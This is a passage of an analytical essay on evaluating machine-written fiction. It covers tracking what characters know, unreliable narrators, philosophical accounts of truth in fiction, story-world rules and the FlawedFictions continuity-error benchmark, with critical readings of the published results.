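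Plot prediction can't be the whole explanation, because in the detection task the character has already acted and there is nothing to predict. Some of the models' written reasoning also contains plain mistakes about what characters know. In one next-action story, a narrator stands at a console with symbols they can't read, and the reader learns that the symbols on a green button mean "Double-press Recall". All six models whose answers Yang and colleagues print chose to have the narrator press it twice. Claude wrote that the narrator now knew the button needed two presses.

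A few of the answer keys also depend on more than what a character knows. In another story, a man attends the wedding of a woman he seems to have loved, unaware that she has planned a dance with him after the toasts. The answer key says he slips out, but not knowing about the dance only removes one reason to stay, and wedding guests generally stay for the toasts. The question is closer to a perspectival one than to one with a single right answer.

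A simple step for anyone using a model judge is to ask it explicitly what each character knows. It is less clear how to help a model write fiction, because it has to track what every character knows in every scene while also handling the rest of the writing.

### Writing the knowledge down

One approach is to have the model state what each character doesn't know. Earlier methods told a model to delete everything a character had missed, then answer from what was left. Jeon and Lee (2026), in *PICTURE*, found that this deletion often went wrong. In a sample of 50 questions, GPT-3.5 kept events the character didn't know about in 18% of cases and removed events the character did know about in 30%.

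Their own prompt leaves the story intact and asks the model to state what the character does and doesn't know. For example, Liam leaves a yard, then Owen moves a radish from a crate to a bottle. The model first writes that Liam doesn't know about the move, then answers that he will look for the radish in the crate. With this prompt, the two error rates fell to 2% and 6%.

GPT-4o got 52.5% of FANToM's false-belief questions right when it answered directly, 76.8% when it reasoned step by step and 91.5% with Jeon and Lee's prompt. Across models and tests, the prompt beat existing ones by an average of 7.3% on such questions. This is more evidence that models often have the ability but fail to use it. However, Jeon and Lee tested only older or small models, so the benefit for current ones may be smaller.

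Their prompt also follows one character at a time, and it sometimes fails when a question is about what one person thinks another believes. Such cases are common in fiction. For example, if Ana hid the letter from Tom in particular, her plan depends on what she believes he knows.

The system in *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* writes stories using a separate record of what each character knows. In the paper's example, Leo leaves a key in a desk drawer, and Mara moves it into a hollow book while he is away. An ordinary memory stores the key's latest location and passes it to the model, which has Leo walk straight to the book. With a separate record for Leo, the model has him check the drawer, find it empty and ask Mara.

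The researchers tested the system on 15 stories, each with 14 chapters and at least 40,000 words. GPT-5 wrote the stories and another model judged them. The average quality score was 90.24 out of 100 with the full system and 86.04 without the records of characters' beliefs. Removing the part that connects events across scenes instead lowered the score more, to 81.05. The scores measure overall quality, not how many knowledge errors the records prevented.

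A second comparison used stories from the benchmark in *Lost in Stories* (2026), whose checker has a category for contradictions in what characters know. Human readers found almost the same density of consistency errors when the writing model had the new memory (0.095) as when it had the whole story so far (0.096). So when a story fits into a model's prompt, separate records may do little for its consistency. They could still matter for longer works, or when giving the model the whole text at every step is impractical.

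### When the narrator is wrong

So far we have assumed that the narrator tells the truth. Wayne Booth introduced the idea of the unreliable narrator in 1961. He called narrators reliable when they speak or act in accordance with the norms of the work, and unreliable when they don't. James Phelan later divided the narrator's job into reporting, interpreting and evaluating. A narrator can do each of these wrongly or incompletely, which makes six types of unreliability.

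Suppose Tom tells the story and says, "On Tuesday I burned an old clock that nobody wanted." He reports the fire accurately but misinterprets what he burned because, as his record shows, he never learned about the letter. A checker that compared his sentence only with the facts would report an error, even though the sentence is what Tom should say given what he knows.

Now suppose he says, "I never touched the clock," and two pages later brushes its ash off his sleeve. He could be lying, or the author could have forgotten who lit the fire. As Shen's handbook entry *Unreliability* sets out, Tamar Yacobi identified five ways in which readers make sense of an inconsistency like this. They can put it down to:

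- a mistake by the author
- the conventions of the genre
- a story world that works differently from ours
- the purpose of the work, which may require the oddity
- the narrator's unreliability

The explanations can conflict. If the author made a mistake, Tom isn't lying, and the same two sentences are a blunder rather than a clever touch. According to Shen, unreliability in literary fiction is usually deliberate and only occasionally a slip by the author, so readers can give a published novel the benefit of the doubt. They have less reason to do so for a language model's story. A judge would never find an error if it attributed every contradiction to an unreliable narrator, but it would mark down every story with a lying narrator if it ignored that possibility. The best evidence is whether the rest of the story uses the inconsistency. Tom is probably lying if Ana later notices the ash, but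 if nobody mentions it again, the author may well have lost track.

Brei, Henry and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying Unreliable Narrators with Large Language Models*, tested whether models can recognize unreliability at all. They collected 817 short first-person texts, about 500 of them excerpts from fiction and the rest blog posts, Reddit posts and hotel reviews. Ten annotators with a background in English literature labelled three forms:

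- The narrator's own language raises doubts, for example through constant hedging or an admission of poor memory.
- Another character contradicts the narrator, or the narrator describes an unreliable past self and shows no sign of having changed.
- The narrator fits a stock type: naïf, madman, rogue or clown.

The annotators agreed substantially on all three, but the models did much worse. The best F1 scores were about 64% for doubtful language, 36% for contradiction by others or an unreliable past self, and 31% for stock types. Some of the decline is due to the number of possible labels, which rises from two to three to five across the three tasks. The newest model tested was o3-mini, so these scores are weak evidence about current models.

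Two of Brei and colleagues' choices limit what an evaluator of fiction can learn from the test. They follow Booth in excluding narrators who lie on purpose, such as Tom with ash on his sleeve, although other theorists count liars as unreliable. They also treat contradictory statements as a sign of an unreliable narrator, but a continuity checker would flag the same statements as errors. To find out whether a model can tell a deliberate contradiction from a mistake, researchers would need pairs of stories that contain the same contradiction, with a later scene that depends on it in only one story of each pair.

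## The rules of a story's world and what is true in a fiction

Readers who infer that Ana's letter burned assume that paper burns in her world as it does in theirs. If the story had begun with a witch making all the paper in the village fireproof, the same readers would conclude that the letter survived, and a later scene of Ana crying over its ashes would look like a mistake.

Checking whether a sentence contradicts a story requires knowing what else is true in that story, and most of that is unstated. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about what makes an unstated claim true in a fiction.

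### Lewis's two analyses

The philosopher David Lewis (1978) started from the idea, in *Truth in Fiction*, that storytellers pretend to report facts they know. Conan Doyle, for example, pretended to be Dr Watson recalling the cases of his friend Sherlock Holmes. Lewis worked out what is true in a story by considering what would be true if the storyteller really were reporting known facts.

He did this with possible worlds. A possible world is a way things could have been, with every detail settled. In some of these worlds, a Dr Watson writes exactly the words that Conan Doyle wrote, but he is reporting what he knows. Each of those worlds has a detective called Holmes in Baker Street. The actual world isn't among them, because Conan Doyle made the stories up.

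The simplest rule would be that a claim is true in the Holmes stories if it is true in all of those worlds. But the stories never mention Holmes's liver, so in some of those worlds he has no liver and gets by without one. The simple rule would therefore leave it open whether he has one. Lewis wanted to ignore such outlandish worlds, so he favoured the worlds that differ least from some starting point. He proposed two starting points:

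- In Analysis 1, the starting point is the actual world. Take only the worlds where someone tells the story as known fact. A claim is true in the story if one of those worlds where the claim holds is closer to ours than any where it fails.
- In Analysis 2, the starting point is what the author's community believed. The comparison has to favour the claim from every world in which all the community's shared beliefs are true. A belief is shared if nearly everyone holds it, nearly everyone thinks that nearly everyone holds it, and so on.

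Under both versions, it is true in the stories that Holmes has a liver and that London is the capital of Great Britain. Neither version determines the liver's size, which seems right.

The two analyses differ over facts that the author's community didn't know. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fiction* (2019), if Napoleon had exactly 100,001 hairs at the battle of Austerlitz, Analysis 1 makes that true in the Holmes stories. Badura and Berto point out in *Truth in Fiction, Impossible Worlds, and Belief Revision* that Analysis 1 also makes it true in the stories that Donald Trump won the 2016 election. Analysis 2 avoids both results because Victorians had no beliefs about either.

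A harder case comes from "The Adventure of the Speckled Band", in which Holmes concludes that a swamp adder climbed down a bell-rope and killed someone. Many readers think Conan Doyle had a Russell's viper in mind. According to Futility Closet's *Truth in Fiction* (2014), a Russell's viper can't climb a rope, so under Analysis 1 Holmes probably got the case wrong. Lewis noted that the story never quite confirms Holmes's explanation. Still, hardly any reader would accept that Holmes was wrong because Conan Doyle knew little about snakes. Analysis 2 can make Holmes's explanation true in the story, but only if it counts beliefs that readers got from the story, since few Victorians can have had a view on whether swamp adders climb ropes.

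Analysis 2 also adds the beliefs of the author's community to stories where they don't belong. Under it, God exists in a Victorian novel that never mentions religion. Badura and Berto describe a worse case, taken from Bonomi and Zucchi, in which a novelist in Nazi Germany who opposes the regime writes about a Jewish hero and a Nazi antagonist. Under Analysis 2, it is true in the novel that the hero is a lesser human being than the antagonist, because the author's community believed it.

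It isn't clear which community's beliefs to use for a machine-written story, since a language model is trained on centuries of text by people who disagreed widely. Badura and Berto use the beliefs of the people who interpret a story instead of those of the people it came from. That suits machine fiction better, because its readers can at least be identified. Their approach also suggests a risk with model judges, which may draw on far more facts about vipers than a story's readers know. Unless instructed otherwise, a model judge may apply something like Analysis 1 and fault the story for an error that no reader would notice.

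### Dragons, zombies and minimal departure

If a story has a dragon called Scrulch and never mentions fire, most readers will still assume that he breathes it. Facts about the real world don't support that assumption, because there are no real dragons and a fireless dragon would be more like the animals we know. Analysis 2 has a similar problem, because few modern readers believe in dragons.

Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"*, replied that readers combine what they learn from several stories, much as a student of history combines several sources. Scrulch breathes fire in the closest worlds where everything that stories have taught us about dragons is honest history, so that trait carries over from other dragon stories into his. García-Carpintero, in *Truth in Fiction Reprised*, argues that Lewis's account survives the standard objections if it is developed in this way.

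But carry-over needs a limit. Lewis remarked that if readers combine Conan Doyle with Agatha Christie and the newspapers, Holmes could arguably have solved the A.B.C. murders sooner than Poirot and would not have needed tapes to catch Nixon. Few people would want a continuity checker to treat those conclusions as true in a Holmes story.

Genre conventions limit what readers can assume about a story's world, but they change over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a zombie story that never describes how its zombies move. By convention zombies stumble, so it is true in the story that they don't run. But fast zombies have been common in films since the early 2000s, so the convention is now weaker evidence. A checker should treat it as a default that a single sentence in the story can override.

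Marie-Laure Ryan proposed a similar rule for ordinary reading, the principle of minimal departure. Readers imagine a fictional world as close as possible to the actual one, changing only what the text requires. The handbook entry *Possible Worlds* gives the example of a winged horse, which readers picture as a normal horse except for its wings.

This is close to Analysis 1, and Mikkonen (2011), in *There is no such thing as pure fiction*, credits the principle to both Lewis and Ryan. The main difference is that Lewis was defining what makes a claim true in a story, while Ryan was describing how readers build a world in their minds. Ryan's approach also helps with gaps in a text. Shakespeare never specifies how many children Lady Macbeth has, and the philosopher Nicholas Wolterstorff concluded that there is no number to know. On Lewis's account, she has a definite number in each world, but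 no particular number is true in the play. Ryan, in *Possible Worlds and Cognition*, argues that readers absorbed in the play think of her as a real woman with a definite number of children, even though they don't know the number. That explains why a sequel could name the children without seeming to contradict anything.

Taken literally, minimal departure would imply that Scrulch doesn't breathe fire, so it needs carry-over from other stories as much as Lewis's account does. Readers' knowledge of those stories has to count as part of the reality they start from.

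### Magic with a price

These principles are harder to apply to a magic system, because a single invented rule can affect everything else in the story's world. Suppose Ana can restore anything that has burned by touching its ash, and each time she does, she loses a memory. Under minimal departure, the rest of her world stays like ours, so clocks still tick and strangers still can't read her mind. But if she has lived in the same village for thirty years, her neighbours would probably save their ashes and be careless with candles. If the story shows them dreading fire like anyone else, the writer may have overlooked this, or Ana may have kept her gift secret.

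Evaluators shouldn't pursue every such consequence. The philosopher Kendall Walton calls some questions about fiction "silly", such as how Othello can speak superb verse in English while in great distress. He thinks principles like Lewis's are only rules of thumb and that no single one governs how people read. An evaluator could reasonably ignore the candles unless the plot depends on a character's fear of fire.

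The rule that the magic's user loses a memory is easier to check. Suppose Ana comes home on Friday, touches the ash and reads her restored letter, and the story doesn't mention a lost memory. By either of Lewis's analyses she has still lost one, because the story has stated the rule, so the omission isn't an error. It would be an error if the next line said that she remembers every day of her life. If she instead reads the letter twice and can't think who wrote it, the story shows the loss without stating it. This is probably the best of the three versions, but a checker that only searched for an explicit statement of the loss would miss it.

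### Stories that contradict themselves

Lewis's method fails when a story is inconsistent. Watson has one old war wound, which is in his shoulder in one passage and in his leg in another. No possible world fits both descriptions, so there is no world where someone tells the Holmes stories as known fact. With no such world to provide a counterexample, every claim about the stories is trivially true, including the claim that Holmes was a short-order cook in Paris.

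Lewis dealt with the inconsistency by dividing the story into consistent versions and finding out what is true in each. In 1978 he counted a claim as true in the whole story only if it was true in every version. Under this rule, which he called the method of intersection, it is true that Watson was wounded, but neither that he was wounded in the shoulder nor that he was wounded in the leg. By 1983 he preferred the method of union, which counts a claim as true if it is true in at least one version. Under this method, it is true that Watson was wounded in the shoulder and true that he was wounded in the leg, but not that he had both wounds, because no version contains both.

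Lewis switched from intersection to union because intersection discards claims that the text explicitly states. The drawback of union is that two claims can each be true in a story without their combination being true. A consistency checker needs union, because intersection would delete both of the conflicting claims it has to report. Someone writing the next Holmes story would do better with intersection, which lets Watson complain about his wound as long as he doesn't say where it is.

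Neither method works for a story that depends on its contradiction. In Graham Priest's "Sylvan's Box" (1997), the narrator opens a box that is empty and also has a small wooden figurine in it. He first suspects a trick of the light, then confirms the contradiction by touch. If we divide the story into consistent versions, the box is empty in one and holds the figurine in another, but no version includes the contradiction that amazes him.

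Richard Hanley and Daniel Nolan avoid the problem by supposing that the narrator is wrong about the box. Badura and Berto object that everything else looks normal to him and that a colleague confirms what he saw. The colleague's confirmation is weaker evidence than they suggest, because we have only the narrator's word for it too. But their broader point is persuasive. Many stories start out realistic and then turn strange, and readers don't usually decide that the narrator of a horror novel must be hallucinating.

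They propose adding impossible worlds, in which a contradiction can be true without making everything else true. Their account then works roughly like this:

1. The people interpreting the story rank all worlds, possible and impossible, by how plausible they find them.
2. As they read, they move the worlds that fit each sentence ahead of those that don't.
3. A claim is true in the story if it holds in all the most plausible worlds that fit the whole text and the readers' common beliefs.

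The worlds that are most plausible to a reader of "Sylvan's Box" contain a box that is both empty and occupied. Priest does not float around in a tutu in any of them, although in classical logic that would follow from the contradiction, as would any other claim.

Badura and Berto's account guarantees hardly any inferences. An impossible world can break any rule of logic, so in principle a story could make "the box is empty and occupied" true without making "the box is empty" true. What counts as true also depends on how readers rank the worlds, and Badura and Berto accept that competing interpretations may leave a claim undecided. An evaluator who applied their account to every story would have trouble calling anything an error, because even the changing location of Watson's wound could be explained by an impossible world. It is safer to reserve impossible worlds for contradictions that the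 story visibly uses. Priest's narrator gapes at the box and tests it, whereas nobody in the Holmes stories seems to notice that Watson's wound has moved.

### Broken rule or revealed exception?

To judge whether a story keeps to its rules, an evaluator needs a list of them and some idea of how firmly each one holds. Here is a possible list for Ana's world, with a dragon added:

| Source of the rule | Example | What can override it |
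|---|---|---|
| The narrator states it | Each restoration costs Ana a memory | A later correction, or signs that the narrator is unreliable |
| A character states it | Ana's grandmother warns that restored animals turn savage | Events that prove her wrong |
| Readers infer it from events | Ana has touched the ash every time, so she probably has to | One clear counterexample |
| The genre supplies it | Dragons breathe fire | Anything the story states or clearly shows |
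| The real world supplies it | Paper burns | Anything above |

The last row is by far the largest because it contains everything a reader knows. In *The Real Foundation of Fictional Worlds*, Friend argues that readers assume everything true in reality is also true in a fiction, unless the work excludes it. Evaluators of machine fiction make a similar assumption. In *Finding Flawed Fictions*, Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025) build on Lewis to define plot holes, and count readers' beliefs as premises alongside what the story states.

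Suppose that on Saturday Ana restores the clock and forgets nothing. This seems to break the rule, but Tom was holding the pan of ash, and a page later he can't say why he burned the clock. The real rule is that a restoration takes a memory from someone touching the ash. Ana had always been alone before Saturday, so she was always the one who forgot.

*Towards a Model-Theoretic View of Narratives* (Castricato, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) takes three terms from psychology for how readers change their picture of a story. Readers *expand* it when they start believing something, *contract* it when they stop, and *revise* it when a new belief pushes out old ones that conflict with it. Tom's lost memory requires revision, because readers have to replace the old rule with a better one. A checker has to be able to revise too. If it goes through the story scene by scene and never reconsiders its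 earlier verdicts, it will report an error when it reaches Saturday and keep reporting it after the explanation.

But a rule can always be revised to fit the story's events. "Restorations are free on Saturdays" would also fit every event so far, and if such patches were allowed, no story could ever break a rule. As with a lying narrator, the best evidence for an exception is whether the rest of the story supports it. Tom's confusion supports the exception here, but nothing in the story supports free Saturdays. Isaac Asimov's novel *The End of Eternity* may be a published example of a broken rule. Lewis believed that it becomes inconsistent by changing its conception of time travel partway through, and he suggested leaving off the final chapters to get a consistent story. That is a sensible way to work out what is true in the book, but it doesn't help the author much.

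### How models furnish a world

A story's rules matter only if the characters have something to do in its world. In *How LLMs Build Fictional Worlds*, Rohrbacher, Nieth and colleagues (2026) studied how much of that world language models present through action and how much through atmosphere. They had four models write four-chapter continuations from the opening sentences of 1,000 works of fiction in English and 1,000 in German, then compared the resulting 8,000 stories with excerpts from the original books.

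A classifier then sorted every sentence by how it presented space. The two most important categories were "action space", which characters move through and where objects have a use, and "perceived space", which characters sense and which sets a mood. The others covered views from a fixed position, descriptions not tied to a character, and sentences that didn't present space at all. The classifier was right on 78% of 600 machine-written sentences, about as well as one could expect given that the two human annotators agreed on 79%.

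Their example from Frank Norris's novel *McTeague* (1899) shows the difference. Norris's hero goes from lunch to a saloon for a pitcher of beer, then to his office, where he crams the stove with coke and settles down to read the paper. In GPT 4.1's continuation of the same first sentence, he stays at the table, turning a battered fork while thunder rumbles in the distance.

In the first 15 sentences, perceived space made up about 19% of the human writing in both languages, compared with about 47% of GPT 4.1's writing in English and 38% in German. All four models used more perceived space than the human authors throughout the English stories. In German, most of the models fell to the human level or below it after the openings, and only GPT 4.1 stayed high. GPT 4.1 used about as much action space as people did, while the other three models used less. The study's headline finding, that models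 write more atmosphere and less action, therefore holds best for English, and the part about action doesn't hold for GPT 4.1.

The comparison has other weaknesses. The English books date from 1800 to 1920 and the German ones from 1780 to 1940, and nobody told the models to write in an old style. Rohrbacher and colleagues found no steady trend within those periods, but that finding doesn't cover later fiction. Sentence length may also matter, because the classifier gave each sentence only one label, and the human sentences averaged 25 to 27 words while the models' averaged 11 to 17. Norris can fit a coat, a stove, a newspaper and a pipe into one "action" sentence, while a model might give the weather a sentence of its own. The models were from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may write differently.

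Atmosphere isn't a fault in itself either. Rohrbacher and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Sears and Weisberg in which readers found machine-written stories more absorbing than human ones, though the study didn't link this to setting. Atmosphere may still make a world's rules harder to learn. Readers learn something about how Ana's magic works if she touches the ash and the page comes back, but not from a paragraph on how mournful the ash smells.

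Measuring setting doesn't show whether a model keeps to the rules it has set up. A test of this needs a rule that conflicts with ordinary knowledge, because otherwise a model could pass by ignoring the story and relying on what usually happens. The Story Cloze Test isn't suitable, since its writers were told to keep to realistic events. A better test would put the fireproof paper back into Ana's story and ask what happened to the letter. The same story without the witch would be a control, to catch a model that has learned to give the surprising answer regardless of the story. To test writing, researchers could ask a model to continue both versions for several chapters and check whether the letter turns up intact only in the one with the witch. They shouldn't remind the model of the rule along the way, because a writer has to remember it without being asked.

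## Plot holes: a definition and a test

If Ana took her letter out of a clock that had burned four days earlier, many readers would call that a plot hole. Film writers commonly use the term, and it covers more than contradictions. Ryan (2009) defines a plot hole as "an inadvertent inconsistency in the logical and motivational texture of a story" in *Cheap Plot Tricks, Plot Holes, and Narrative Design*.

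Ryan argues that plot holes arise when an author wants a scene that sensible characters would never bring about. The author can force the scene with a "cheap plot trick", such as a wild coincidence, or can ignore the problem and leave a hole. In "Little Red Riding Hood", a hungry wolf meets a girl in the forest. Instead of eating her there, he runs ahead, eats her grandmother and waits for the girl in bed. Ryan's explanation is that the bedroom scene makes a better story, so the storyteller started with it and worked backwards.

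Ryan calls a hole unbridgeable when a character's main decisions defy common sense like this. Her example of a fairly harmless hole is in *Citizen Kane*, where reporters investigate Kane's dying word although he died alone and nobody could have heard it. The hole could be fixed by having a servant overhear the word a few hours before his death, without changing the rest of the film.

Unlike most narratologists, Ryan openly judges plots here, so she needs a standard for what makes them good. She accepts a flaw in the logic if it leads to a good enough scene that the author couldn't have reached with a smaller flaw. By that standard, the wolf's delay is probably justified. She adds that readers forgive more in a horror story than in a detective story.

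Writing guides usually list several kinds of plot hole, which Ahuja and colleagues illustrate with these examples:

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Continuity error | Dr Watson's war wound moves |
| Out-of-character behaviour | The wolf puts off his meal |
| Factual error | In *Titanic*, Jack has fished on Lake Wissota, which didn't exist until five years after the ship sank |
| Impossible event | In *The Dark Knight Rises*, police officers walk out clean-shaven after months underground |
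| Unresolved storyline | In *Game of Thrones*, the mysterious Quaithe makes prophecies that never play out |

Their own test covers only continuity errors, which they argue are the most general kind of plot hole because out-of-character behaviour and impossible events also contradict something the story has established. This argument fits a miser who gives away his fortune for no reason. It fits the wolf less well, since nothing in the tale establishes that he always eats people on sight, and it doesn't cover an abandoned prophecy, which contradicts nothing in the story.

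### When the rest of the story implies the opposite

Ahuja and colleagues define a continuity error by removing one statement from a story and asking what follows from the others. If F is the set of all statements that are true in the story, then a statement *e* is a continuity error when

F without *e* ⟹ not-*e*

In words, the rest of the story implies that *e* is false.

Suppose *e* is "On Saturday she takes the letter out of the clock." In the rest of Ana's story, the letter is in a clock that Tom burned on Tuesday. No sentence in the story states that burned clocks stay burned, so by this definition *e* isn't an error, even though the fire seems to rule it out.

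An extended version therefore adds the reader's beliefs to the premises, but only those that are true in the story by a test like Lewis's that starts from the world as readers believe it to be. The belief that burned clocks stay burned passes this test in the realistic version of Ana's story, so the Saturday sentence is an error there. The same belief fails in the version where Ana can restore things from their ash. For *Citizen Kane*, the relevant belief is that nobody hears a man who is alone.

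Whether a detail counts as an error depends on whose beliefs we use, as with the climbing snake in the Holmes story. Jack's fishing trip is an error only for the few viewers who know when Lake Wissota was created.

The definition also classifies both sentences in a contradiction as errors. If we remove the sentence about the fire instead, the rest of the story has Ana opening the clock on Saturday, which implies that Tom didn't burn it, so the sentence about the fire is an error too. That is reasonable, because the author could fix the story by changing either sentence, but a checker that reported both would count one mistake twice.

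A more serious problem, which Watson's wound also caused for Lewis, is that everything follows from a contradiction in classical logic. Suppose we remove the harmless sentence "Ana leaves for the coast". The fire and the Saturday sentence still contradict each other, so together they imply that Ana never left. A single contradiction therefore makes every statement in the story count as an error. Ahuja and colleagues acknowledge that this is too harsh and leave the repair to work such as Badura and Berto's on impossible worlds.

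A simpler fix is to require that the premises used against *e* be consistent with each other. The fire is consistent with the belief that burned clocks stay burned, and together they rule out what happens on Saturday. No consistent set of statements from the story rules out Ana's departure.

Even with this repair, the definition leaves out two parts of Ryan's account. It makes no exception for contradictions the author intended, so the box in Priest's story that is both empty and occupied counts as a plot hole. It also treats harmless and unbridgeable holes alike, so the number of continuity errors in a story is a poor measure of how badly they damage it.

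In practice, people apply a looser standard than strict implication. Ahuja and colleagues told their annotators that a clash isn't an error if the story or common sense can explain it. For example, a character who wears a coat in one scene and not in the next has presumably taken it off. But in a model answer they gave to human readers, they treat it as an error that a boy hired to look after sheep and cows later looks after horses, even though the squire who employs him could have given him the horses as well.

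### Planting an error in an old story

To test whether a model can find continuity errors, researchers need stories in which they know where the errors are. Ahuja and colleagues made theirs by damaging old stories from Project Gutenberg, a free library of mostly out-of-copyright books:

1. GPT-4o divides a story into three acts: setup, conflict and resolution.
2. It lists facts from the first act and rates from 1 to 4 how much the later acts depend on each. Only facts rated 2 or 3 stay on the list, because changing a trivial fact may alter nothing and changing a central one may produce nonsense.
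3. GPT-4-turbo rewrites the whole story as if one of these facts were false, with as few changes as possible.
4. The program joins the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts.
5. It discards stories with more than five changes or with an unchanged later act. GPT-4o then examines the changed lines five times, and the story survives if at least four of the verdicts are that they create an error.
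6. At least three people check each surviving story, and the majority decides.

One of the stories is about a recluse, Old Man Eckert, who never speaks of his own affairs and then disappears. In the altered version, his neighbours discuss the disappearance in light of "the personal stories Eckert had shared over the years".

People accepted about 70% of the stories they checked. The resulting benchmark, FlawedFictions, has 207 altered stories and 207 unaltered ones, averaging about 730 words. A second set has 200 fairy tales of 1,200 to 4,000 words, 97 of them altered. Paid annotators checked only a third of the longer stories, and the lead author checked the rest.

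This method can create only plot holes in which a later act contradicts a fact from the first act. It can't create an abandoned storyline or a contradiction between two events in the final act.

### How people and models did

FlawedFictions has two tasks. In the first, a reader decides whether a story contains a continuity error. In the second, localization, the reader must also quote the sentences that introduce the error and the sentences they contradict. An answer is counted as correct if it includes at least one correct sentence of each kind, or, for an unaltered story, if it reports no error. A reader who always reports no error scores 0.50 on both tasks, so a localization score of 0.68 is only 0.18 above that baseline.

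The human scores come from nine undergraduate English majors, who read 50 of the stories, with three responses per story. In the table, the share of unaltered stories flagged is calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Reader | Altered stories flagged | Unaltered stories flagged | Accuracy | Localization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 12% | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83% | 31% | 0.76 | 0.67 |
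| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a second check | 63% | 15% | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| o1, low reasoning effort | 44% | 3% | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | 45% | 18% | 0.64 | 0.58 |

In the second check, another copy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet judges whether each proposed error is legitimate. If it rejects one, the first copy tries again.

The students and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have almost the same scores for different reasons. Claude located the planted contradiction in 64% of the altered stories, while the students, judging by their scores, located only about 48%. But Claude also objected to nearly a third of the unaltered stories. An editor who wants to catch every error might therefore prefer Claude, though an author who wants to avoid false objections might prefer the students.

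All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to current ones. The types of mistake may be more durable:

- **Motives.** A man called Halvor tells the trolls who invade his house every Christmas that he still has his "big cat", a visitor's white bear. Claude reported an error because the bear wasn't his. Halvor was bluffing.
- **Keeping count.** A widow has lost seven sons and has one young son left. GPT-4o thought that all her sons were dead, so it objected when one grew up.
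- **Genre.** A talking dog returns from the dead to save his master in court. Claude accepted the talking but not the return.
- **Rules.** A buzzard promises to try on no suit of feathers more than once, then tries on several suits. Claude thought that he had broken his promise.

People rarely made mistakes like these. They mostly overlooked details, which fits their lower rate of both catches and false alarms.

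More reasoning made little difference. Raising o1's effort from low to high changed its localization score from 0.65 to 0.64. The smaller o3-mini wrote more than five times as much, and its accuracy rose from 0.55 to 0.63, but its localization score fell from 0.52 to 0.47. The exception was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which rose from 0.55 to 0.66 with extended thinking. Ahuja and colleagues observed that reasoning models often made a wrong guess and did not revise it.

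The models did much worse on the longer stories. The best of them, o1, scored 0.61 for accuracy and 0.53 for localization, while always answering "no error" would have scored 0.51 on both. At high effort, o3-mini flagged 84% of the altered stories and about 93% of the unaltered ones. Nobody measured human performance on this set, so it isn't clear how much harder the longer stories are for people.

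Length matters partly because longer stories have many more pairs of sentences that could contradict each other. A story of 50 sentences has 1,225 pairs, and a story of 200 has 19,900. Checking each pair in isolation doesn't work. Ahuja and colleagues tried this on the short stories with a program trained to recognize contradictory sentences. It flagged every altered story and most of the unaltered ones, but located only 2% of the planted errors, because sentences that clash on their own are often consistent in context. Length was still a problem for model judges in 2026. Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, found that a judge reports far fewer contradictions per word in stories of 50,000 words or more, because it can't list them all.

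### A small model that beat the English majors

In *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks*, Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2025) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the short stories, rewarding it for each correct yes-or-no answer. Its accuracy on stories it hadn't trained on rose from 57% to 89%. Their most accurate version reached 94%, with answers six tokens (words or parts of words) long. The test set had only about 62 stories, but the improvement is too large to be luck.

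The small model may have learned to recognize machine-written prose. It would be surprising if it had learned from about 290 stories to follow plots much better than English majors do, with almost no written reasoning. In FlawedFictions, all the stories with errors, and only those, contain sentences by GPT-4-turbo. In one Arthurian legend, an added passage calls Sir Launcelot's leadership "a testament to his unmatched skills", which contradicts nothing but hardly sounds like the rest of the legend. The Story Cloze Test had a similar weakness, since a classifier could often pick the right ending from its style.

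Ahuja and colleagues had also worried that models might take a related shortcut by recognizing the unaltered stories from their training data. They therefore made a version of the test in which the error-free stories were complete rewrites from step 3, so that both groups contained machine-written prose. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did about as well on it as on the original, which suggests that they weren't relying on style. But neither model had trained on the benchmark, and such training rewards a model for using any cue that helps it answer correctly, including style.

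Removing the first act is a simple test of whether the trained model uses style. Every planted error contradicts something in that act, and the two later acts come from the same rewrite, so the remaining text should contain no planted error. A model that relies on the plot should then fall to about 50% accuracy, while one that relies on signs of machine-written prose would still do well.

Another version of the test may be more useful for judging fiction. In this version, GPT-4o created the error-free stories by taking the altered ones and adding an explanation meant to resolve each error. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both did much worse on it. People didn't check these stories, so some explanations may have failed. If most of them worked, though, the models detected the inconsistency but failed to account for the explanation, which would be a serious fault in a judge of mysteries or other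 stories with a twist.

### Errors in summaries and modern retellings

Ahuja and colleagues also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the second check to detect errors in model-written text. They had several models summarize 200 fairy tales in about 1,000 words each and retell the 207 short originals in a modern setting without magic. The detector flagged 31% of the full fairy tales and at least 45% of each model's summaries. It flagged 14% of the short originals, while its rate for the retellings ranged from 27% for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 53% for GPT-4o-mini.

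Some of these errors are real. In one summary, a merchant sells the same cat three times, because the model left out that the cat returned to the ship after each sale. In another, a dragon chases a prince partway through the dragon's year-long sleep, because the model left out the brothers who woke the dragon. Other cases are doubtful. In one retelling, a hero uses a sword last seen in a company's vault, and the story doesn't explain how he got it. That is a gap in the story, but he could have borrowed the sword.

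Most of the detector's flags on the human originals are probably false alarms, since the rates of 14% and 31% are almost the same as its false-alarm rates on the two benchmark sets. A few may be real errors. Human reviewers accepted eight of the 37 objections that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without the second check, had made to unaltered stories.

A detector like this can't establish that a particular story has an error. On the short benchmark set, 81% of its flags were right, but half the stories in that set had errors. In a batch of 100 similar stories where only 10 had errors, it would flag about 6 of the 10 and about 13 of the other 90, so about two-thirds of its flags would be wrong.

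Comparing rates between groups of stories is safer, because false alarms raise the rate in both groups. We can even correct for them:

share of stories with errors = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

If the detector has a detection rate of 63% and a false-alarm rate of 14%, about 27% of Haiku's retellings and 80% of GPT-4o-mini's would contain an error. These estimates assume that the detector works as well on modern retellings as on old tales with planted errors. It may not, because the retellings draw objections that the originals don't. For example, the detector flagged one retelling because a horse and a fox could talk.

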